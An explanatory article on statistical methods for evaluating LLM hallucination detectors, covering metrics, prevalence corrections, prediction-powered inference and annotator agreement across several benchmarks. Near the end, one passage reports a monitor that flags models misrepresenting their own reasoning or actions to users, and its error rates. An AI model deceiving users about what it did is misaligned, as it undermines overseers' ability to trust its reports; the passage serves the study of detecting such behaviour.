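They consider judge A better in both cases because it preserves more of the true difference between models. But false positives add noise, so a larger measured difference can be harder to detect. Suppose two models have format problems in 20% and 25% of their responses, and each judge reads 10,000 responses from each model. Judge A would measure a gap of 1.1 points, which is 3.0 standard errors. Judge B would measure a gap of 1.0 point, but this would be 3.4 standard errors and so clearer evidence of a real difference.

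MCC equals J × √[x(1 − x) / y(1 − y)], where x is the true rate and y is the flagged rate. So for detectors tested on the same material, the one with the higher MCC is better at separating a small difference from sampling noise. J is more useful when the benchmark is so large that sampling noise hardly matters. The main danger is then that the detector's error rates vary between models, and a higher J makes the results less sensitive to that variation.

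Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy on a labelled sample was the best judge for ranking the models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the judge with the highest average of the two classes' F1 scores, 68% for accuracy and 62% for ordinary F1.

This supports balanced accuracy over those three measures, but the simulation did not include MCC or kappa. It also drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges did worse than chance. Developers usually choose between detectors that all do better than chance, and balanced accuracy's advantage may be different for those.

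### Correcting the flagged rate

Once researchers know how the detector's errors distort the flagged rate, they can reverse the distortion. Rogan and Gladen (1978) did this for disease screening in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Solving the earlier equation for x gives their formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction when a language model is the judge. The table applies it to three of the nine models in TEA-Bench, including those with the highest and lowest flagged rates.

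| Model | Tools | Responses flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No | 61.05% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 25.50% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 21.60% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 14.72% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 8.78% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 5.41% | −3% |

The correction leaves a flagged rate of about 23% unchanged, because false flags and misses cancel out there. It raises the rate above that point, where misses outnumber false flags, and lowers it below that point. The detector undercounts hallucinations in the 150-response sample, but it probably overcounts them for models that rarely hallucinate.

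A rate of −3% is impossible. It arises because the detector flagged only 5.41% of responses for Qwen3-8B with tools, while its estimated false positive rate of 7.2% implies that it should flag about 7.2% even if a model never hallucinates. That estimate comes from six false flags among 83 responses, and its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 15%. If the true false positive rate were at the bottom of that interval, the corrected rate would be about 3%.

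These corrections are only illustrative. TEA-Bench averages its rates by dialogue, so the formula also requires the detector to be equally accurate in short and long dialogues. The formula does not apply directly to the benchmark's hallucination rate, because that rate also depends on the factual content label.

Applying the same error rates to every model cannot change how the models rank, but it can change the size of an effect. For example, tools reduce GPT-4o-mini's flagged rate by about a third and its corrected rate by nearly half.

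### How uncertain the corrected rates are

The corrected rate is uncertain because researchers estimate the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity from samples. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error. Without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

(1/J) × √[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁]

Here y is the flagged rate among n responses and x is the corrected rate. The human check contains m₁ hallucinated responses and m₀ others. Dividing by J makes the correction very unstable when a detector is only slightly better than chance.

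After the adjustments, the 95% interval is 68% to 92% for Qwen3-235B without tools and 0% to 4% for Qwen3-8B with tools, ignoring sampling error in the flagged rates. If the error rates apply to both models, Qwen3-235B clearly has the higher rate, but its exact rate is uncertain.

The formula also shows which extra labels would help most. When a model rarely hallucinates, nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, so annotators should label more responses without hallucinations. When it hallucinates often, they should label more hallucinated responses. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample to work out the best split between the two kinds of response.

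Some developers only need to know whether a model's hallucination rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the detector's error rates. With the TEA-Bench error rates, a 10% limit on the true rate becomes a 14.1% limit on the flagged rate. Because humans checked few responses, the flagged limit then drops to 9.8%, even if the detector judges an unlimited number of responses. The lower limit keeps the chance of approving a model whose true rate exceeds 10% to about 5%.

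GPT-4.1-nano without tools has a flagged rate of 11.35%. It would pass if the detector's error rates were known exactly, but it fails when they are estimated from only 150 human labels. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed another kind of correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It does not estimate sensitivity and specificity. Instead, it measures how far the detector's total is off in a labelled sample and adjusts the full set by that amount:

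corrected rate = flagged rate in the full set + (hallucinated share of the sample − flagged share of the sample)

In the TEA-Bench sample, the annotators found hallucinations in 44.7% of responses and the detector flagged 38.0%, so the correction adds 6.7 points.

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

corrected rate = hallucinated share of the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the full set − flagged share of the sample)

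A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the λ that minimises the random error. When the full set is very large, this λ equals the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated minus the share of unflagged responses that are hallucinated. In TEA-Bench this is 0.89 − 0.17, or 0.72.

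Suppose all 150 labelled responses had come from one model, and the detector then flagged 35% of a much larger set of that model's responses. The table compares the estimates, ignoring sampling error in the larger set.

| Method | Estimated true rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 44.7% | ±8.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 40.3% | ±7.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 41.7% | ±6.0 points |
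| PPI++ | 42.5% | ±5.6 points |

With PPI++, the 150 labels are about as informative as 300 labels without a detector, because PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by 1 − MCC², which is about one half here. This practical use of MCC does not depend on how anyone weighs false flags against misses.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the detector is imperfect. They also tested both methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. The language models judging the answers were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so dividing by J greatly increased the error.

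Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled sample has a different hallucination rate from the full set, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can fail in that case. For Qwen3-8B with tools, prediction-powered inference would add 6.7 points to the flagged rate and estimate that 12% of responses are hallucinated, while Rogan–Gladen gives a figure below zero. The 6.7 points come from a sample in which 45% of responses were hallucinated, so the detector had many hallucinations to miss. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs labels for a random sample of responses from the model being evaluated.

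If researchers are willing to label responses from each model, they may not need Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for Rogan–Gladen to be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly, even under the most favourable conditions. With the TEA-Bench error rates, it is more precise only if the true hallucination rate is between about 33% and 43%. Its main advantage is that one set of labels can serve many models. TEA-Bench has 18 combinations of model and tool access, and 150 labels for each would add up to 2,700.

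### When error rates differ between models

The main objection is that a detector may not be equally accurate on every model. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 30% of their responses, and the detector catches 76% of those hallucinations. If it wrongly flags 3% of the first model's remaining responses and 15% of the second's, it will flag 25% of the first model's responses overall and 33% of the second's. Applying the TEA-Bench correction to both would widen this false gap from 8 points to 12.

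There are two reasons to expect such differences in TEA-Bench. The detector found factual content in 70% of the responses in the human check but only 52% of the responses from Qwen3-8B with tools. Responses without factual claims give the detector less to flag by mistake, so its false positive rate may be lower for that model. Tools could also change the error rates, because the detector has to compare claims with search results as well as what the user said.

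*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem can reverse a comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers, and two language models judged their answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
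|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong result larger, and nothing in the interval indicated the error. Using separate error rates avoided this confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. This example is extreme because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The TEA-Bench detector is much better on average.

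*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied a detector of unsupported claims, which is closer to TEA-Bench. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. In a check of 288 responses, the detector had an overall F1 of 0.92, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% across conditions. Each condition had only 48 responses, and the differences in false positive rate were not statistically significant.

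A larger check compared the same models' responses to the same questions under different prompts. According to the detector, expressing confidence in a model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with neutrally asking it to reconsider. According to the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. Another language model, not people, assigned those labels. The study therefore shows that two automatic methods can disagree about an effect, but it doesn't show which one is right.

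More responses would not fix this kind of error. As Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, more responses only make a biased estimate more precise. The judge's errors only rescale the difference between two versions of a system if the judge is equally accurate on both, but they can reverse the result if its accuracy differs.

Supporters of a shared correction can reply that the detector and its prompt are the same for every model. Lee and colleagues rely on this argument but acknowledge that the length or style of a response may affect the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. This would help if length explained the differences between models, but each group would need enough human labels.

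Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a strong reason not to use the same correction for both models. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence in favor of sharing the correction, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. Even with 150 labels for each of two models and a J of about 0.69, the interval would extend about 0.16 either side of the estimated difference. The TEA-Bench check has only about eight labels per combination of model and tool access, far too few for this test.

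Separate labels with PPI++ are safer when researchers can afford them. At the original TEA-Bench annotation rate, 50 labels for each of the 18 combinations would cost at most $4,500. If the detector's MCC stayed near 0.71, the margin of error would be roughly 10 percentage points for a model that hallucinates in about 45% of its responses. That would confirm large differences between models, but not small ones.

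Some TEA-Bench findings probably hold even without those labels. Tools cut Qwen3-235B's flagged rate from 61% to 26%. If its true rate had stayed at 78%, the detector's sensitivity would need to have fallen from 76% to about 31% to produce that drop. But tools lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's flagged rate by only one point, from 41.85% to 40.85%, and a two-point fall in sensitivity could explain that.

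## Should a detector's score change when hallucinations become rarer?

Suppose a company checks a detector on one model's responses, then runs it on a newer model that hallucinates less. The detector still catches the same share of hallucinations and wrongly flags the same share of other responses. Supporters of balanced accuracy think its score should stay the same, because the detector has not changed. Its score should fall if measured by precision, MCC or kappa, because a larger share of its flags is now wrong.

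### The TEA-Bench detector at four prevalences

If x is the prevalence, precision depends on sensitivity and specificity as follows:

precision = (sensitivity × x) / [sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)]

The numerator of precision is the share of all responses that the detector correctly flags as hallucinated. The denominator adds the share it flags by mistake, which grows as hallucinations become rarer because there are more non-hallucinated responses to flag.

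The table varies only the prevalence of hallucinations, while the TEA-Bench detector's sensitivity stays at 0.761 and its specificity at 0.928. The first column shows the actual sample, in which 67 of 150 responses were hallucinated.

| Measure | 45% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Hallucinated share of unflagged responses | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
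| F1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PABAK | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

If 1% of responses were hallucinated, the detector would catch 76 of the 100 hallucinated responses in a set of 10,000. It would also flag about 716 of the other 9,900, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

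At any prevalence, a flag multiplies the odds that a response is hallucinated by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is about 10.5 for this detector. Flags are therefore wrong more often than right when prevalence is below about 8.7% (odds of 1 to 10.5).

These precision figures are rough because the specificity is estimated from only 83 responses, six of which were falsely flagged. Across the 95% interval for specificity, precision would range from 21% to 54% at a prevalence of 5%, and from 5% to 19% at a prevalence of 1%.

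To keep a precision of 89% at a prevalence of 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 non-hallucinated responses, compared with one in 14 now. A check the size of TEA-Bench's could not confirm such a low rate, because even with no false flags among 83 responses, the 95% interval would extend to about 4%.

### How to read the table

The fall in precision matters a great deal to anyone who acts on flags. An editor who deletes every flagged sentence would mostly remove errors at 45% prevalence, but mostly remove good sentences at 1%. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this change.

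Unflagged responses become safer to rely on as hallucinations become rarer. At a prevalence of 45%, one unflagged response in six contains a hallucination, and at 1% about one in 390 does. Much of that safety comes from the model that wrote the responses, though, because at 1% a reader with no detector would still meet a hallucination in only one response in 100.

MCC and kappa fall because the flags become a poorer guide to which responses are hallucinated. Flagged responses are still more likely to be hallucinated than unflagged ones, but the gap shrinks from 72 percentage points to 9.

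AC1, PABAK and accuracy rise as the flags get worse, because correctly unflagged responses make up a growing share of the sample. AC1 is highest in the table, at 0.92, when nine in ten flags are wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.99 in the same case.

Precision, MCC and kappa have a different weakness in that they are hard to compare between samples. Suppose another detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, both lower than the TEA-Bench detector's, and its developers test it on a sample in which half the responses are hallucinated. Its precision would be 0.82, its MCC 0.56 and its kappa 0.55. At a prevalence of 5%, the TEA-Bench detector would score only 0.36, 0.49 and 0.45. A reader who compared only these scores would choose the worse detector.

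Collot and colleagues varied prevalence in a simulation to test how it affects the choice between detectors. They chose detectors on labelled sets that were roughly balanced (30% to 70% positive), mildly unbalanced (5% to 20%) or very unbalanced (0.5% to 5%), then measured how much worse each chosen detector was at ranking models than the best available one. When they chose by accuracy, this loss more than doubled from the balanced sets to the very unbalanced ones, but it increased only slightly when they chose by balanced accuracy.

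A detector's expected balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, but the estimate has a wider margin of error when hallucinations are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 150 responses would contain 1.5 hallucinations on average, and 22% of such samples would contain none, which leaves sensitivity undefined.

Sensitivity and specificity therefore transfer better between studies, provided the detector's error rates stay the same. Readers can use the formula to calculate precision at the prevalence they expect.

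### How common hallucinations are in practice

Few studies measure how common hallucinations are in ordinary conversations. Ren and colleagues built their dataset, AuthenHallu, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges, then removed any that were unsafe, duplicate or incomplete, or that had very short or very long user messages, which left about 48,000.

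They then grouped the conversations by topic and excluded groups that mostly involved writing stories or code, because hallucinations are hard to judge there. They chose 400 of the remaining 25,600 conversations in proportion to the size of each group, taking those closest to each group's centre. This covers common topics well but leaves out unusual requests.

The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates and times. Ren and colleagues use a broad definition that includes answers that do not address the request, such as a description of what amphetamines are when the user asked how to make them. The annotators labelled 157 responses as conflicting with known facts, so a definition limited to factual errors would give a rate of about 20%. The 25 models in the dataset are several generations old.

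Newer figures come from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access check the answers for factual errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results for four models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
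|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

These figures count false claims whether or not the model had a source for them, and the last column leaves out minor errors. If errors were independent, gpt-5-thinking, with about 7.5 claims per response, would have at least one error of any size in about 29% of its responses. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of questions about a set of documents, found that responses with any hallucinations averaged 1.5 to 4 of them, depending on the tool.

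The OpenAI figures also come directly from the grading model, with no correction for its mistakes. People agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked. If they marked no more claims as wrong than the grader did, the grader must have marked at least 12.5% of the checked claims as wrong. That is well above its 4.5% rate for gpt-5-thinking, so the check probably used material with more errors than that model produces.

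OpenAI's later reports are less useful for estimating prevalence. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives hallucination results for three sets of deliberately difficult prompts and warns that they "do not reflect production prevalence". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and says that error rates there should be much higher than in normal use.

On the difficult prompts, one of the GPT-5.6 models made about 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced. If a similar improvement in ordinary use cut prevalence from 5% to 2%, the TEA-Bench detector's precision would fall from 36% to 18%.

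Hallucinations can be much more common in specialised services. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates a rate of 21.9% for a Korean financial service that retrieves documents before answering. Human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 responses as having some kind of error, and experts confirmed hallucinations in 224 of the 434 they examined closely. The researchers applied that share to all 960. The estimate assumes the other 1,305 responses contained no hallucinations, so it is probably too low.

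Hallucinated responses can also be the majority. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, models hallucinated in 58.3% of their answers on average. The lowest rate was 40%, but each model answered only 15 questions. Fan and colleagues report rates from 30% to 85% on HalluHard.

The next table shows how the TEA-Bench detector would perform at some of these prevalences if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The sources define hallucination differently, so the rows illustrate the effect of prevalence and do not predict results on these datasets.

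| Material | Prevalence | Precision | Hallucinated share of unflagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts, gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 35% | 1% |
| ChatGPT prompts, gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 58% | 3% |
| Korean financial service | 21.9% | 75% | 7% |
| AuthenHallu | 31.4% | 83% | 11% |
| Coding assistants | 58.3% | 94% | 26% |

When most responses are hallucinated, the main risk is trusting unflagged responses. Qwen3-235B without tools has a corrected hallucination rate of 78% in TEA-Bench. At that prevalence, 97% of the detector's flags would be correct, but nearly half of the unflagged responses would contain a hallucination.

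Hallucination rates can also differ between simulated and real conversations. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations when assistants talked to people than when they talked to simulated users. The researchers think this is because people asked for more specific details, such as weather forecasts and web links. However, people judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, so some of the gap could come from the labelling. TEA-Bench uses simulated users, so its hallucination rates may not apply to conversations with real users.

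### Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses

When hallucinations are rare, researchers can find more of them by labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which researchers divide items into groups and choose how many to draw from each.

Suppose the TEA-Bench detector judges 10,000 responses, 5% of which are hallucinated. It flags 1,067 and leaves 8,933 unflagged. If annotators label 300 from each group, they should find about 107 hallucinated responses among the flagged ones and 4 among the unflagged ones. A random sample of 600 would contain about 30 hallucinated responses.

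The raw counts from this sample are 107 true positives, 193 false positives, 4 false negatives and 296 true negatives. Some measures calculated from these counts are badly wrong for the full set.

| Measure | Raw sample | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Precision | 36% | 36% |
| Hallucinated share of unflagged responses | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 76% |
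| Specificity | 61% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| MCC | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| AC1 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Precision needs no reweighting because it uses only flagged responses, and the annotators labelled a random sample of those. Without reweighting, sensitivity is too high because the sample includes 28% of flagged responses but only 3% of unflagged ones, so it contains too few of the detector's misses. Specificity is too low because the sample has too many false flags relative to true negatives.

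To reweight the counts, researchers multiply each one by the number of responses in its group and divide by the number labelled in that group. Each flagged response in the sample represents 1,067/300, or about 3.6, responses, and each unflagged one represents 8,933/300, or about 29.8. The four counts become about 381 true positives, 686 false positives, 119 false negatives and 8,814 true negatives. Researchers can calculate every measure from these reweighted counts.

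Reweighting removes the bias but can leave a large margin of error. The estimate of 119 missed hallucinations comes from only four labelled responses. With sampling error in that group alone, sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 89%. A random sample of 600 would give a similar range, 59% to 88%. Equal sampling does narrow the interval for precision, from 25–48% to 30–41%.

Researchers who mainly want to measure sensitivity should therefore label more unflagged responses than flagged ones. In this example, the most efficient split is about six unflagged responses for every flagged one.

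When a benchmark has equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated items, sensitivity and specificity need no reweighting, but the measured precision applies only to an even split. In *Delulu*, half of the code completions are hallucinated, and about 99% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 42% of its flags would be correct if 1% of completions were hallucinated.

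Researchers can adjust such a benchmark to a new prevalence by giving more weight to the non-hallucinated items, which is equivalent to using the precision formula. But this assumes that the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new material. Weighting flagged and unflagged groups does not require that assumption, because the labelled responses come from the material the researchers want to describe.

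Collot and colleagues also warn against balancing a set after it has been labelled. Discarding items from the larger class wastes expensive labels, and adding items to the smaller class can make the set less like real data.

### Whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed

Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a detector's error rates may differ between the models it checks, because a language model can judge its own responses, or those of related models, differently from others. This could matter in TEA-Bench, where six of the nine models belong to the Qwen family and the unnamed detector might too.

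The TEA-Bench results suggest that specificity varies. Sui and colleagues simulated users who wanted practical steps and users who wanted emotional validation first. When Qwen3-8B had tools and talked to the second kind of user, the detector flagged only 1.62% of its responses. Even if all those flags were wrong, the false positive rate would be at most about 2%, unless the detector had missed a huge number of hallucinations. The human check found a false positive rate of 7.2%, with an interval from 3% to 15%. Six of the 36 combinations of model, tool access and user type had flag rates below 7.2%.

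One likely reason is that these responses contained few facts. The detector found factual content in only 30% of Qwen3-8B's responses to users who wanted validation. If false flags occur only on responses with factual content, the human check implies a false positive rate of about 13% on those responses, or 4% overall for this model and user type. The overall rate is still above 1.62%, but the difference could be sampling error.

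Precision may therefore fall less than the first table suggests if a model hallucinates less because it makes fewer factual claims. With a false positive rate of 2% instead of 7.2%, precision at 5% prevalence would be 67%, not 36%. But if the model hallucinates less because it checks its facts better, there is no reason to expect fewer false flags.

A detector's specificity can also change on the same responses when it sees more of the conversation. Ren and colleagues first had each detector judge every response with only the user's message, then had it judge the second response in each conversation again with the first exchange included. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published precision and recall imply that specificity across all 800 responses fell from 81% to 57%, while recall rose from 49% to 61%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, older model, and some other detectors changed much less. Still, a detector's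 error rates on opening responses may not apply later in a conversation.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card contains another example, a monitor that detects deception. The monitor read models' written reasoning and flagged responses that misrepresented what the model had thought or done. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. On conversations representative of real use, it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

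If half of the internal set had been deceptive, those scores would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged at least 20% of ordinary responses, about ten times the share it flagged for gpt-5-thinking. Either less than about 10% of the internal set was deceptive, or the monitor had a much lower false positive rate on ordinary conversations than on the internal set. The second is plausible if OpenAI filled the internal set with difficult cases.

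Either way, the 81% may not hold in real use. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of non-deceptive responses and kept its recall of 84%, about 80% of its flags would be correct on o3, but only 53% on gpt-5-thinking. The only reason for the difference would be that the newer model deceived users less often.

Comparing J between models, as Fiedler recommends, could miss a difference because lower sensitivity on one model might cancel out higher specificity. Comparing the two rates separately avoids this but needs many labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 3% and 7%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 460 non-hallucinated responses from each model. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 76% to 60% would take about 130 hallucinated responses from each. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its responses, finding 130 would mean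 reading about 2,600 randomly chosen responses.

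## Can the annotators' labels be treated as the truth?

Precision, recall and balanced accuracy treat every disagreement as the detector's error, while kappa measures agreement between the detector and the annotators without assuming that either is correct. Swapping the two in the TEA-Bench table would lower precision from 89% to 76% and raise recall from 76% to 89%, but kappa would still be 0.70.

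Kappa is therefore the more cautious choice when the labels are doubtful, but it doesn't show who was wrong. The detector and the annotators disagreed on 22 of the 150 responses, and kappa would be the same whether the detector or the annotators had made all 22 mistakes. To find out, researchers need a second set of labels or a careful review of the disagreements.

### Two annotators and 107 claims

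For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues had two people label the same claims. In this benchmark, models are asked to cite a source for each factual claim. The detector, built on GPT-5-mini, extracts the claims and runs up to five rounds of web searches for each one, reading the full text of promising pages and PDFs. It then checks whether the cited source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

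The two postgraduates did the same job by hand for ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often they agreed, and how often three detectors matched their shared verdict. SAFE, a system from 2024, runs five Google searches per claim but uses only the short snippets from the results.

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
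| HalluHard's detector and the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The last column matters more for the benchmark's results. Under the published prompt, a claim with a bad reference automatically fails the content test too, so the content label is nearly the same as the final verdict.

The rows cover different claims, so the higher scores for all three detectors in the middle column don't mean that they agree with people better than people agree with each other. The first row, which measures agreement between annotators, is consistent with a set of 107 claims where the annotators agreed on 100 about the reference and 99 about the content. The detectors' scores are consistent with those 100 and 99 claims, apart from a small rounding difference in one score. Fan and colleagues therefore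 seem to have scored the detectors only on claims where the annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones.

Putting the disputed claims back makes the comparison fairer. When two annotators disagree on a yes/no question, a detector must agree with exactly one of them, so each disputed claim counts as half an agreement on average. HalluHard's detector would then agree with a single annotator about the reference 93.9% of the time, about as often as the other annotator did. It would agree about the content 85.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% between the annotators. The detector can therefore stand in for a second person in judging the reference, but not yet in judging the content.

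The detectors' ranking is less certain. HalluHard's detector beat SAFE on content by six claims out of 99. The 95% interval for its score of 87.9% runs from 80% to 93%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the claims come from ten answers.

### Why 93% agreement is hard to interpret

Fan and colleagues don't report kappa or how many claims the annotators rejected, so readers can't work out how much agreement to expect by chance. They also don't say which models wrote the ten answers, but they report how often some models' claims failed each test on research questions. The next table shows what kappa would be at four of those rates if both labellers rejected claims at the same rate.

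| Test and model | Claims that fail | Chance agreement | Kappa between annotators | Kappa between detector and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4% | 88% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Reference, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 38.6% | 53% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Content, GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 51.6% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Content, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 83.9% | 73% | 0.72 | 0.55 |

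The same 93.5% agreement between annotators could mean a kappa of 0.45 or 0.86. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the answers without web search, a detector that rejected every claim without reading it would match about 84% of the content labels, more than SAFE did. Raw agreement also does not show the direction of the errors. A detector could agree with the annotators 88% of the time whether it is too strict, which raises every model's measured hallucination rate, or too lenient, which lowers it.

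### What people and detectors disagree about

Some disagreements between the postgraduates were slips, such as overlooking a publication detail. Others involved citations that gave only an author and a year, where one annotator would accept a plausible match while the other decided the work was off topic.

When the annotators disagreed about content, it was mainly because one was stricter and wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted a paraphrase. More careful reading would not settle these disagreements, because the annotators were applying different rules.

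The detector's disagreements with the annotators were similar. It rejected one reference because the citation gave pages 637–644 and the publisher's record gives 637–645, but the annotators considered the citation close enough. Another answer credited sample classroom questions to a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The detector rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book, but the annotators accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice.

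Both cases count as detector errors in the first table, but the detector was arguably right both times under its instructions. The published prompt for legal claims requires it to reject a reference if any detail is wrong and a claim if any part lacks support, and Fan and colleagues describe the prompt for research questions as similar.

The detector clearly made other errors itself. In a separate check, one person reviewed 100 of its verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about content. The detector had rejected a genuine appeals court decision because its searches could not confirm the page numbers. It had also accepted a claim that turned a ruling about one product name into a general rule about puns in trademarks. These percentages are probably too high because the reviewer judged whether each verdict was right instead of labeling the claims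 without seeing the verdicts.

SAFE can wrongly reject a claim because it has seen only part of the source. It rejected a claim about particle physics that the full article supported, because the snippets it saw did not mention the claim. In about half the cases where HalluHard's detector was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had seen too little of the source. An annotator who skims a long document could make the same mistake.

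### Agreement depends on what people have to judge

Two other studies show how widely agreement varies. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes two collections of Arabic questions and answers used in a competition for hallucination detectors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) examines invented figures in financial summaries written by versions of a small language model.

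| Material | What the annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic answers, first collection | Whether the answer is hallucinated | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Arabic answers, second collection | Whether the answer is hallucinated | 0.92 |
| Arabic answers, second collection | Which detailed type of hallucination it contains | 0.80 |
| Financial summaries | Invented amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 0.88 |
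| Financial summaries | Invented amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 0.66 |
| Financial summaries | Unsupported trends, such as "revenue increased" | 0.45 |

The annotators of the first Arabic collection had a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question. This left them little room to disagree, since they were comparing short answers with verified ones. They labelled 14,059 responses from 17 models, and the range in the table covers the kappas for each model.

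High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. If a verified answer is wrong, both annotators will probably make the same mistake. They could also agree because they follow the same debatable rule. For example, one question is when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The response "In the year 1945" gives the correct year but is labelled as hallucinated, presumably because it did not correct the university. An annotator with different instructions might have labelled it correct.

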